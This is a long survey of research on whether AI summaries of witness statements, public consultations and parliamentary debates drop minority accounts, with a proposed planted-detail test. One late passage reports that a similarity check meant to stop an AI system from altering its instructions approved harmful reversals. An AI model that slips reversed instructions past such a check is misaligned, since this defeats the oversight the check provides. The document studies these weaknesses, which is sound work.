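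The study also looked for differences by race and gender. On a four-point scale of accuracy, the psychologists gave Llama 3.1 8B's summaries an average of 3.33 for white interviewees and 2.92 for Black ones, and 3.54 for women and 2.71 for men. They rated only eight interviews, two for each combination of race and gender, so these averages could easily reflect the individuals rather than their groups. Automatic measures provide better evidence because they compared summaries with the original interviews for all 154 people. With the two Llama models, white men's summaries stayed closer in meaning to what they had said than some other groups' summaries did. With Qwen, Black men's summaries strayed furthest. The researchers describe many of the shifts as small. But if a tool is even slightly less faithful to some speakers, its summaries may lose the most from the accounts of people who already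 had lower standing, like the *Titanic*'s crew.

*Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (Bhardwaj, Arora and Akhtar, 2026) uses 376 question-and-answer testimonies about 149 events, most of them crimes. For each testimony, the system writes separate summaries of what happened, what the witness asserted as fact, and what the people involved were like. Every summary must begin with the words "According to the witness", which attributes the claim to its source. Llama 3.1 8B writes the summaries, and GPT-4o mini reviews them in the roles of a police officer, an inspector and a senior inspector before the system revises them.

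Feedback from a role-played review raised the system's score on event summaries from 74 to 86 out of 100, but the score came from the same kind of review. Measured against summaries written by people, the improvement was slight, with ROUGE-L rising from 27.1 to 28.5. Scores were lower for serious crimes such as murder and kidnapping (80.0) than for petty ones (88.4).

Human summaries are also an imperfect standard. In the paper's worked example, a witness describes a delivery boy who finds a dead man in a bathtub and then hears a woman threaten to kill him. The three human-written summaries printed below the transcript mention the woman's $400 tip and blonde hair, but not the body or the threat. The paper may have shortened them, since the dataset's event summaries average about 150 words and the one printed has about 30. If they are complete, a model that left out the murder would match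 them better than one that reported it.

### Statements with a known truth

None of these tests required a model to merge conflicting witness statements about an event whose true course the researchers knew. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) came closest in *VERISCENE*. They used Claude, with advice from legal practitioners, to write 25 fictional incidents, including fires, falls and traffic accidents. Each incident has a hidden true timeline, several simulated forensic photographs, and two or three witness statements. One statement is reliable. Another contains a planted error of time or position, and some incidents have a further statement that contradicts another witness. The published totals of 65 statements, 40 of them unreliable, imply that two unreliable witnesses outnumber the reliable one in 15 incidents.

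The system gives every photograph and statement fragment an identifier. Gemini then drafts a narrative that cites these identifiers for each claim, and lists the contradictions it found. Claude checks the draft for ignored evidence and unresolved contradictions, and sends it back for correction, with a limit of three drafts. A fixed rule settles disputes by letting photographs and physical evidence override testimony. Finally, the system turns the narrative into a video of the incident.

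On 20 test incidents, the narratives scored 0.72 for factual consistency, which is roughly the share of true events they included. A single prompt containing all the evidence scored 0.60. The advantage is modest, because both scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 between incidents. The judge was also Gemini, the model family that had drafted the narratives. Checking raised the share of evidence cited from 84 to 90 per cent. In 19 of the 20 incidents the process used all three drafts, so Claude's check of the second draft was still returning corrections.

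Fu and colleagues don't report how often the system resolved contradictions correctly, or whether it kept details that only the reliable witness had given. Their rule would have helped in the *Titanic* case once the wreck was found, but physical evidence also needs interpretation. The benchmark's pictures show victims after their rescue, looking unharmed, and the drafting model repeatedly treated this as a sign that they had not been harmed. The team had to explain in the prompt when the pictures were taken. Otherwise, the rule would have favoured the misread picture over the account of a witness who saw the injury. In the Kyles case, the gun and the purse were also physical evidence, and the defence argued that someone had planted them.

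Data for testing how models merge accounts are scarce. Finger and colleagues knew of no collection with overlapping accounts, an agreed timeline and a merged reference text. Fu and colleagues invented their incidents because no public dataset paired legal evidence with a known account of what physically happened. The interrogation dataset averages about two and a half testimonies per event, so researchers could use it to test merging, but Bhardwaj and colleagues summarised each testimony separately.

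Existing results suggest that such a test would find that the models studied so far can omit a detail only one witness mentions. In the robbery example, only one of six witnesses mentions a second car. If the others say nothing about it, there is no contradiction to detect, and a prompt that asks the model to preserve conflicts will not help. Whether the summary includes the car then depends on how important the model rates it, and the life-story summaries show that a model can omit even a death in the family.

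If one account mentions a second car and two others say there was only one, the model has to connect these claims. The models that Hossain and Karmaker tested often failed to make such connections. The merged account could then leave out the second car, or mention it in one place and describe a single car in another. A test like the one on the night attack would not show either failure, because it gives the model the rival claims side by side.

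## Do AI summaries of public consultations leave out dissent?

Public consultations mostly collect opinions, so a good summary should show readers that some people dissented and why. Researchers have checked this using summaries written for experiments, two summaries published by the Canadian government, and debates in the European Parliament. They found that unusual opinions fare somewhat worse than common ones, but it is harder to establish by how much. British officials who evaluated their own consultation software mostly measured how well it handles common opinions.

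### Three thousand opinions on ten questions

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, asked people in the United States ten questions and collected 300 answers to each. Five were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how AI had changed the respondent's life. Eighteen models, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5, summarised between 10 and 300 answers at a time.

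A further 4,500 people supplied the standard for judging the summaries. Each wrote an opinion on one question, read a summary of other people's answers, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it reflected that opinion. They also rated how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers trained a small language model on these ratings and used it as an LLM judge to score each summary against every opinion that had gone into it. (The judge agrees only moderately with people, and less on questions it was not trained on.)

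The models' average scores across the four ratings differed little, ranging from 0.550 to 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off.

### Two definitions of a minority

To study minority opinions, the team collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions. One asked whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and the other asked how AI had changed the respondent's life. The models summarised all 1,000 answers to each question together.

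The team defined a minority in two ways. The first included only respondents who said in the survey that they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States.

The other definition used embeddings. For each answer, the researchers compared how crowded the space around it was with how crowded it was around the answer's 20 nearest neighbours:

isolation = average density around the 20 neighbours / density around the answer

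An answer similar to many others has an isolation of about 1, and an outlier has a higher value. The team sorted the tariff answers into positive, negative and neutral groups and the AI answers into eight topics, then marked the most isolated tenth of each group as the minority.

The table shows how much lower the minority's average score for representation was than everyone else's.

| Definition of minority | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
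|---|---|---|
| Respondents who said they differed from most people | up to 0.08, depending on the model | about 0.02 |
| Most isolated answers | 0.03 | 0.04 |

When the team picked groups of the same size at random, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002. The embedding method gave a similar result on the original ten questions, with an average gap of 0.036, compared with 0.001 for random groups. The gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model.

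The two definitions mostly picked out different people. Fewer than 10 per cent of the answers marked by either method were marked by both. The published figures for tariffs imply about 110 self-declared dissenters and 108 isolated answers, with 18 people in both groups. If the groups were unrelated, about 12 people would be in both by chance. People evidently have little idea how unusual their opinions are. One respondent who was unsure whether tariffs would help felt in the minority, although many others had written similar answers. Another, who used AI to help ferment kombucha, did not feel unusual.

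Neither definition identifies the smaller side of the argument, which most readers would call the minority. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 respondents supported the tariffs. The embedding method would mark the most unusual tenth of the supporters and the most unusual tenth of the opponents. The supporters might also believe that most Americans agreed with them, in which case they would not call themselves a minority. A summary could therefore represent both sides in proportion and still show these gaps. The embedding result is closer to what happens to a divergent detail, because it concerns unusual reasons and experiences.

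### Is a gap of 0.04 large?

The judge's scale makes the gaps look smaller than they are. A rating *r* from 1 to 5 becomes (*r* + 1)/8, which leaves both ends of the scale for judgements in which people compared two summaries. One point on the five-point scale equals 0.125, so the average gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point and the largest gap of 0.08 is about two thirds of a point. The average gap is also about half the 0.072 difference between the highest and lowest overall averages among the 18 models.

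The average gap of 0.3 of a point is modest, but some people's losses could be serious. Summaries might reflect everyone in the minority slightly less well, or one minority respondent in ten might fall from a rating of 4 to a rating of 1 while the other nine lose nothing.

The random groups show that the gap is not due to chance or to the size of the minority, but they don't show that the models are biased. A summary with room for ten points will reflect common opinions better than rare ones whoever writes it, and most officials would not want it to include the comment about kombucha. The judge may also give unusual answers lower scores because it saw few like them in training. The study did not include human summaries of the same length, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

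An earlier version of the abstract, on Stanford's page for the paper, also warns of bias from the order of the opinions, but the revised abstract does not. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report that an opinion's place in the list had no consistent effect for two models that summarised 500 or 1,000 answers, although their list of contributions still mentions order bias. Order may matter little in such a large set because many people hold similar opinions, so a model that skims the middle of the list will probably find the same points near the beginning or the end.

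Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI models can help thousands of people deliberate together, but they cite this study when they call preserving minority views in summaries "a non-trivial demand".

### An audit of Canada's AI consultation

Canada's government asked the public about its national AI strategy in 2025 and received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. The department in charge sorted them with several language models, had staff review the results at several stages, and used the output in drafting a public report. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared two of the report's summaries with the responses they covered. The summaries, one about education and skills and the other about safe AI and public trust, were each six sentences long.

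The audit computes an embedding **e**ᵢ for each person's response and an embedding **s**ⱼ for each sentence of the summary. The coverage of person *i* is

c(*i*) = maxⱼ cos(**e**ᵢ, **s**ⱼ)

A person's coverage is the similarity between their response and the summary sentence closest to it. For comparison, Mahajan drew six responses at random, treated them as the summary, and repeated this 2,000 times.

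| | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,496 | 2,757 |
| Average coverage by the official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage by six random responses | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Difference | −9.1% | −8.0% |
| Respondents classed as excluded | 16.9% | 15.3% |

The official summary represents people worse than six random responses do, but the comparison favours the responses. Each response combines a person's answers to as many as three questions, while the summary is split into single sentences. The responses also share the respondents' everyday style, and embeddings partly reflect style. Mahajan describes a baseline that rewrites the official summary in a neutral style to separate vocabulary from content, but the results section reports only three other baselines. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the 8 or 9 per cent is lost content.

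The statistical evidence is also weaker than the audit suggests. The random draws had a standard deviation of 0.024 for education and 0.022 for trust, which puts both official summaries about two standard deviations below the average draw. If the draws followed a normal distribution, about 2 per cent of them would do as badly, but the audit reports a probability below 0.1 per cent. On a second measure, which compares the whole set of responses with the summary's sentences, the trust summary was less than one standard deviation worse than a random draw.

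The share of people classed as excluded is almost useless for judging how well a summary represents people. The audit counts people as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. In any normal distribution, about 16 per cent of values fall below that line, however good or bad the summary is. Doubling everyone's coverage would leave the percentage unchanged.

### Which respondents scored lowest

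The cut-off does show where the lowest scores are concentrated. Mahajan grouped the responses by similarity, and a language model read the ten responses nearest each group's centre and named the group. If the summaries had represented all groups equally well, about 16 per cent of the responses in each would fall below the cut-off. The table shows the groups with the highest and lowest published rates.

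| Topic | Group | Responses | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building trust through education and regulation | 584 | 1.7% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
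| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | AI integration in education systems | 357 | 0.3% |
| Education | Workforce skills for the digital economy | 335 | 0.0% |

The table does not quite support Mahajan's conclusion that the summaries excluded dissent, although Mahajan calls the pattern unambiguous. Nearly everyone in the group that was sceptical of AI in education scored above the line. On the trust topic, the published totals imply that at most about ten of the 415 people in the sceptical group fell below it, which is not surprising because the last sentence of that summary reports strong scepticism and demands for strict regulation. Half of the group that wanted transparency and regulation fell below the line, although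 its label does not sound like dissent.

Pooled together, people in the critical groups were about four times as likely as everyone else to fall below the line. In education, about 34 per cent of people in the three groups with critical labels did, compared with about 8 per cent of everyone else. In trust, the figures were about 30 and 8 per cent. The same groups came out worst with two other embedding models, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of embedding.

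Part of the difference could come from how the critics write, but the length of their responses explains little of it. Short responses scored about 0.04 lower than longer ones after adjustment for other features, while the most distrustful group scored 0.22 below the average. Low coverage can also result from fair paraphrase. Mahajan gives the example of a summary that turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into concerns about job displacement, which keeps the objection in a weaker form but uses very different words. The audit therefore treats a low score as grounds for investigation, not as proof of exclusion.

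The coverage formula can also overstate how well a summary represents sceptics. Embeddings are poor at separating a claim from its denial, so a sceptic may score well against a sentence that contradicts her. To check for this, the audit used GPT-4o-mini to compare each sentence of the education summary with the responses closest to it. Four of the six sentences toned down what respondents had said, one matched, and one reversed it. In the reversed sentence, people valued critical thinking above narrow technical training, whereas the nearest respondents had wanted the humanities to replace training in AI. On the trust summary, the model's judgements changed too often between runs to be usable. Six sentences judged by a small model are thin evidence, but they suggest that summaries soften criticism more often than they omit it.

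Mahajan also argues in the audit, wrongly, that the overlap in key phrases is too lopsided for honest compression. Only 13 per cent of the key phrases in the education responses appear in the summary, while 77 per cent of the summary's key phrases appear in the responses. A summary made of six responses copied word for word would show an even larger gap, because all of its phrases would come from the public but nearly all of the public's phrases would be missing.

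The audit also looked at the 2,392 people who answered on both topics. Of these, 154 fell below the line on both, about three times as many as chance would produce. Mahajan suspects that some people write in a way that summaries miss, whatever the subject. But people who reject AI in schools are also likely to reject it elsewhere, which would produce the same overlap.

The audit may have missed some dissenters. It removed responses of fewer than five words, so it did not count anyone who wrote only "Ban it". It also removed 154 responses in French, one of Canada's two official languages.

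The audit shows that responses from critics of AI were further from the published text than other responses were, but it doesn't show that AI caused the loss. Staff checked the models' output and wrote or edited the report, and the audit doesn't compare the report with a summary that people produced without AI. Civil servants were also softening criticism in their reports long before language models existed.

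### Who drops out of a parliamentary debate

Parliamentary debates allow a more exact test, because the record shows who said what and a good summary should name the speakers. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, 2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates, containing 1,242 speeches by 708 members. The debates are from 2005 and 2006 because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts.

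The researchers scored each summary by giving it to another model, without the speeches, and asking that model to write out everything the summary attributed to a particular speaker. They then rated how closely the result matched the original speech, from 0 to 1. Speakers get a low score if the summary leaves them out or attributes their words to someone else. Ordinary measures barely penalize misattribution, since the words are still in the summary.

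A speech's position in the debate made a large difference for most of the models. The table gives scores calculated from the curves that Cunningham and colleagues fitted to their results. In the last column, the model summarised the debate in steps.

| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker | Middle speaker, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
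| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The Claude models favoured those who spoke early. The two small models favoured those who spoke near the end and left out many who spoke in the middle entirely. GPT-5 treated speakers most evenly. In a parliament where the larger parties speak first, a model that favours early speakers will also favour the larger parties, even if it doesn't take party membership into account.

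Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers didn't change this pattern, and it made GPT-5's summaries worse, lowering the implied score for a middle speaker from 0.42 to 0.28.

Summarising in steps worked better. The model first summarised each speech under fixed headings (the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and the proposals), then merged the speeches heading by heading, and finally wrote the debate summary. This evened out the scores, partly by lowering high ones. Claude Sonnet 4's score for the first speaker fell from 0.46 to 0.38. Merging by heading seems to matter. When Phi-4 and Gemma 3 merged the speech summaries directly into one text, their summaries favoured the last speakers more than before, and Phi-4's implied score for the last speaker rose from 0.19 to 0.55.

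These results appear to contradict the finding that order had no effect on summaries of 1,000 opinions, but that test measured the loss of opinions, while this one measured the loss of names. A summary that skips one respondent in a consultation can still include that person's opinion if others share it, but no other speaker can make up for a missing member of parliament. A witness's position in the prompt should therefore matter more when no one else reports the same thing.

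Cunningham and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for speaking order, the Claude models covered left-of-centre groups more fully than other groups, and that Phi-4 did so once it summarised in steps. The gap came from omitting more of what the other groups had said, not from attributing false statements to them. The Parliament's largest group at the time was the centre-right European People's Party, so the gap did not simply reflect group size. The experiment doesn't show why the models covered the left more fully.

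Members who spoke languages with less text online also fared worse, though speaking order had a stronger effect. This happened even when the models worked from the Parliament's English translations, so some of the loss may have occurred when the translators worked through a third language, or may reflect how poorly the scoring handles smaller languages.

### Software that sorts the responses

The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult that sorts responses by theme instead of writing a summary. Consult compiles a list of themes for each question, which officials revise and approve. A language model then labels every response with the themes it mentions, and officials see how many responses raised each theme. A dissenting view can disappear if no theme on the list fits it, or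 if the model doesn't label the responses that raise it.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first evaluation of an AI tool on a live consultation, which was about regulating cosmetic procedures in Scotland. Officials checked the tool's labels for every response and left them unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. The tool's F1 score against the corrected labels was 0.76.

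Both the tool and the officials could use the label "Other" for a reason that was not on the list. The tool used it 47 times and the officials 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed the tool's label "No reason given", because they had found a reason that the tool missed.

Some of those labels were mistakes, and some officials used "Other" for responses that were simply negative. But Makinson and colleagues conclude that the list was incomplete and that the tool was poor at noticing this. The officials later found that most of the missing minority themes had been on the tool's original long list and were dropped when the tool and the officials shortened it.

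The tool can rank themes correctly while missing much of the support for rare ones. The evaluation plays down the tool's errors because they hardly changed the ranking. The report gives full counts for one question with ten themes. By the officials' count, the tool missed 17 per cent of the mentions of the four most common themes and 33 per cent of the mentions of the other six. It found only half of the ten responses that raised the rarest theme, which still came last in both rankings.

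In a larger test, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to a consultation on health and disability benefits, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The tool's F1 score against a single reviewer was 0.816, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The Incubator takes this to mean that the tool agrees with people more than people agree with each other.

The comparison is unfair because every reviewer began with the tool's labels and corrected them. If two editors each change a quarter of a draft in different places, each edited version will be closer to the draft than to the other version, even if the draft is poor. A fair comparison would need reviewers who labelled the responses without seeing the tool's labels.

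This evaluation also excluded from its ranking test any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of the responses to a question, on the grounds that such themes would have little influence on the overall interpretation. With about 4,000 responses per question, a theme that nearly 200 people raised could be left out.

Reviewers marked 4.5 per cent of responses, or about 3,200, as raising something that was not on the list. The Incubator for AI reasonably infers that the list missed no common theme. But the list could still have missed rare themes, because those 3,200 responses could contain many different objections, each shared by a few dozen people.

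The evaluation checked whether the tool served disabled people less well and found almost no difference. Responses fell outside the list 4.41 per cent of the time for people who reported a health condition or disability and 4.39 per cent of the time for those who did not. This is useful evidence about which groups are heard, but a group can be well represented on average even when its dissenting members are not.

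### Looking for rare themes on purpose

The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, built a similar tool that also searches for "golden insights", themes that only a few people raised but that could matter for policy. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the tool found 90 per cent of 749 such themes.

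The 90 per cent figure is probably too high, because the officials who drew up the final list of 749 themes started from the tool's own suggestions. They could add themes the tool had missed only if they found them in the random sample of responses they read. The live consultations averaged about 6,200 responses per question. If five people raise an objection that the tool misses, an official who reads 200 responses has about a 15 per cent chance of seeing any of the five. The officials would therefore have missed most of the rare themes the tool missed, and the evaluation would not count these as misses.

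The department's other results show how much this kind of checking can raise a score. For common themes, it also ran a blind test, in which people listed themes without seeing the tool's list. The tool found 75 per cent of their 165 themes, compared with 90 per cent when officials started from its suggestions. Its F1 score for labelling responses was 0.75 in the blind test and 0.93 in the other test. The two tests covered different sets of questions, which may account for some of the difference. The department did not run a blind test for rare themes.

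Even so, the tool could be better at finding rare objections than the manual method it replaces. Officials who work by hand usually build their list of themes from 100 to 200 responses, so they will miss most points that only a handful of people make. The tool reads every response. In the blind test, half of its themes matched nothing on the human lists. The Department for Transport suggests that some of these were real themes the analysts had missed, some were too minor for them to list, and some may have been invented by the model, but the department did not count how many were of each kind.

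## How can the loss of minority accounts be measured?

A fair test of whether a summary keeps minority accounts needs a list of those accounts compiled without the software. The British transport department had no such list for its rare themes. The test's designers also have to decide which accounts count as minority accounts, whether to use cases where the truth is known, what a summary must do to keep an account, and what to compare the result with.

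### What to score

The simplest definition of a minority account in testimony is one given by few of the witnesses who addressed the point. Witnesses who didn't address it should not be counted, as in the *Titanic* tally. Minority opinions can be defined in other ways, and the choice matters because the two definitions in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* picked out mostly different people.

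The designers of a measure also have to decide how much space a minority deserves. *WARP* (2026), which concerns answers drawn from many people's opinions, includes a prompt that tells an LLM judge to prefer the answer covering more distinct viewpoints, even if rare opinions get disproportionate space. The same answer would score lower on a measure of proportional balance.

If nobody knows what happened, a test can show whether a summary kept an account but not whether the account should have been believed. The truth is known for famous historical cases, but it is often in models' training data, so invented events are safer to test with.

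Suppose twelve people witnessed a warehouse fire. Ten saw the first smoke in the office, but two, a driver and a cleaner, saw it in the loading bay. The alarm log shows that the loading bay detector went off first. The table scores five possible sentences on the four things a summary can get right.

| Sentence in the summary | Mentions the minority account | Names its sources | Gives their number | Settles the conflict correctly |
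|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fire began in the office. | No | No | No | No |
| There were reports of smoke in the loading bay. | Yes | No | No | No |
| The driver and the cleaner saw smoke in the loading bay first. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The alarm log shows that the fire began in the loading bay. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The driver and the cleaner saw smoke in the loading bay first, and the alarm log supports them against the other ten. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

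Many tests score only whether a summary includes an account. The guidelines for *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023), a benchmark built from news articles, count a source's statement as covered if the summary mentions or supports it in any words. A summary that reduced a nurse's testimony to "there were reports" would get full credit for covering it.

Attribution needs its own score, and Creanga and colleagues had their LLM judge rate it separately from neutrality. Scoring it requires checking both that a sentence is linked to a source passage and that the passage supports it. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a summariser that links every sentence to a source passage, but warns that the link doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the sentence.

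*RECON* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that work from long records, has a test item that shows how to score the last column. In it, Laura Kim saw Marcus Webb leave a library towards a clinic, David Nguyen said he was in a café, and a traffic camera recorded him near the clinic. Each wrong answer has a label. Believing Nguyen because of his profession is "authority bias", and calling the two witnesses equally credible is "false equivalence". These labels show why a model chose the wrong account, which an error rate alone does not.

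### What to compare it with

Human summaries are an imperfect standard because people leave things out too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. More than half of the discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts. A test that used these notes as its answer key would penalise a model for including what the clinician left out.

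*OmitEHR* (2026) learns from clinicians' past summaries which kinds of sentence they tend to keep, then flags sentences of those kinds that an AI summary leaves out. Two doctors reviewed 25 hospital admissions. Its flags included an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary that at least one doctor confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a method that relied on language models throughout. *OmitEHR*'s method suits routine facts such as a change of medication, but if applied to witness statements, it would never flag the kinds of detail that past summary writers usually left out.

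Random selection is a useful lower limit, as in the audit of Canada's consultation. The summaries being compared must also be similar in length. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's summaries read well but scored low on coverage, apparently because they were shorter and more abstract. It is also useful to compare a summary with one twice as long by the same model. If the longer summary includes the minority account, the shorter one left it out for lack of space. If the account is still missing, the model probably gave it little weight.

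### A planted-detail test

A planted detail is a claim that an experimenter inserts in chosen accounts to count how often it survives in the summary. Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) built an early test of this kind in *Summary of a Haystack*. They had language models write sets of about 100 documents around lists of specific facts, and recorded which documents contained each fact. Systems then summarised one subject at a time and cited their sources. A summary scored 100 for each fact it covered fully, 50 for partial coverage and 0 for none, with a separate score for citations. To control length, the prompt asked for as many bullet points as there were facts. But every fact appeared in at least five documents, so the test couldn't show what happens to a claim with only one source.

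Fu and colleagues added a known truth by giving each of their invented crime scenes a hidden physical fact that resolves the case, such as a scorch pattern showing that someone had poured and lit a liquid. A narrative that misses this fact can score at most 0.5 for factual consistency. But each scene has only two or three witnesses, too few to vary the size of the majority.

An experimenter can combine the two designs using the warehouse fire. The experimenter writes twelve witness statements of 20 sentences each. In 1, 2, 4 or 6 of them, one sentence places the first smoke in the loading bay, and in the others one sentence places it in the office. The file also contains an alarm log showing that the loading bay detector went off first. Each file has a twin with the same statements but a log in which the office detector went off first. The loading bay account is therefore true in half of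 the files, and the statements alone don't reveal which half. The experimenter repeats this for 200 different fires and asks for a 15-sentence summary each time.

Chance survival is the share of summaries that would contain the detail if a program drew 15 of the 240 sentences at random. With one sentence containing the detail, it is 15/240, or 6 per cent. With *k* such sentences it is

1 − C(240 − *k*, 15) / C(240, 15)

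where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* sentences from *n*. The results in the third column below are invented, to illustrate how to read such a test.

| Statements containing the detail | Survival by chance | Survival with an imaginary model | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 6% | 8% | 4 |
| 2 of 12 | 12% | 40% | 7 |
| 4 of 12 | 23% | 75% | 6 |
| 6 of 12 | 32% | 95% | 3 |

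A detail given by one witness survives in this model's summaries no more often than a random sentence would, while a detail given by four witnesses usually survives. On a graph of survival rate against number of witnesses, the line starts at chance and rises steeply. It would be flat if the number of witnesses had no effect.

The 95 per cent margin of error for a survival rate *p* over *n* fires is about 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. For a rate of 40 per cent over 200 fires, that is 6.8 points, so the true rate probably lies between 33 and 47 per cent. Halving the margin would take 800 fires. If two models each summarised a different set of 200 fires, a gap between 40 and 50 per cent would be barely larger than chance would usually produce. Giving both models the same fires makes the comparison more precise.

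### Why the false version matters

If survival were the only measure, a model that repeats everything it reads would score well. The twin files show this problem, as in the next illustration, which again uses invented figures. In it, two of the twelve statements contain the detail.

| Imaginary model | Mentions the loading bay when it is true | Mentions it when it is false | States it as fact when it is true | States it as fact when it is false |
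|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the majority | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeats everything | 95% | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| Uses the alarm log | 90% | 60% | 85% | 5% |

The model that repeats everything has the highest survival rate, but it does not distinguish true details from false ones. The model that uses the log states the detail as fact 80 percentage points more often when it is true than when it is false. It still mentions the false detail in 60 per cent of summaries. A fair summary can mention a false detail if it explains that the log contradicts it, so the test has to count mentions and endorsements separately.

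The two summaries of each fire share nearly all their source text, so an analysis should compare them as a pair. Suppose in 30 fires a model mentions the detail only when it is true, in 10 it mentions the detail only when it is false, and in the other 160 it treats both versions alike. If the log made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about once in 450 tests. Because the summaries share source text, anyone estimating uncertainty should also resample whole fires instead of single summaries, as Fox and colleagues did with whole consultations.

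A third version of each file could leave out the log. The summary should then report both accounts without stating either as fact. Because no physical evidence overrides the witnesses, this version also shows how a model handles copying. Four people might have seen smoke in the loading bay from different positions, or one might have seen it and told the other three. If the statements make this clear, the summary should mention four witnesses in the first case, and one witness and three people who heard it from her in the second. The experimenter can also introduce copying into the majority by having everyone else get the office version from the shift manager's message. A model that writes the same summary whether or not the witnesses copied is treating copied statements as independent. The tests that have an exact answer can show how much weight partial copies deserve.

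### Planting cleanly

A planted detail can appear in a summary even if the model did not take it from the testimony. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), researchers put a few words from a model's earlier answer into a source document and asked the question again. Those words appeared in 60 to 74 per cent of answers even without being planted, because the model tended to repeat itself. The fire test needs a similar control, in which no witness mentions smoke in the loading bay. If 5 per cent of those summaries still place the fire there, perhaps because warehouse fires often start in loading bays, the survival rates are up to 5 percentage points too high.

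The detail must also appear only where the experimenter put it. When Fox and colleagues tried to delete every trace of a fact from a medical note, only 71 of their 126 attempts passed their checks. In many of the others, a trace of the fact survived or the edited note no longer read naturally. Witness statements are just as repetitive, and a firefighter who mentions hosing down the loading bay first has partly revealed the answer.

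Style is another possible giveaway. In *MOLDCAST*, Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) studied software that searches for passages contradicting a given sentence. On standard benchmarks, the software kept 79 to 95 per cent of its advantage over a simpler method even when its learned part had no access to the sentence. GPT-4 had written the contradictions in two of the three benchmarks, and the software could identify them by style alone. Banerjee and Usbeck replaced these benchmarks with real Wikipedia edits in which every sentence is the right answer to one question and the wrong answer to another. The fire test can do something similar by making the office the minority version in half of the fires, so that a vivid sentence about the loading bay doesn't consistently favour the minority version.

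### What embedding scores miss

An embedding score like the one in the Canadian audit takes the least effort to apply to thousands of summaries, but the summary sentence it rates closest to a statement may contradict that statement. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two sentences about research grants that differ only in "may be" and "may very well be" have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises the similarity to 0.98.

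Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a similarity check meant to stop an AI system from changing the meaning of its instructions when rewriting them. The check approved all 15 faithful rewrites, but it also approved all 56 harmful ones. One of these changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" and had a similarity of 0.96. Weakening "must" to "should" and changing a quantity were among the changes the check handled worst. The cut-off was too lenient, but even the best cut-off for the test data did little better than guessing.

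Part of the problem is that reversing an instruction often changes one word, while restating it faithfully can change nearly all of them. In Frias's test sentences, reversals shared about 72 per cent of their words with the original, and full restatements about 6 per cent. The embeddings therefore placed the reversal closer to the original in all 180 comparisons. When Frias made reversals and paraphrases overlap equally with the original, the two best of nine set-ups, given one of each, would have ranked them correctly 79 to 90 per cent of the time. These tests were small, with ten pairs of texts in each group.

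Banerjee and Usbeck's Wikipedia test seems to contradict this result, because plain similarity scored the sentence that agreed with the query above the one that contradicted it almost 99 per cent of the time. But Banerjee and Usbeck made each query by translating a sentence into German and back, and kept only translations that preserved every number and capitalised word. Summary writers change much more. A summary that dropped the minority account also has no agreeing sentence, so the contradicting one becomes the closest match and may get a high score.

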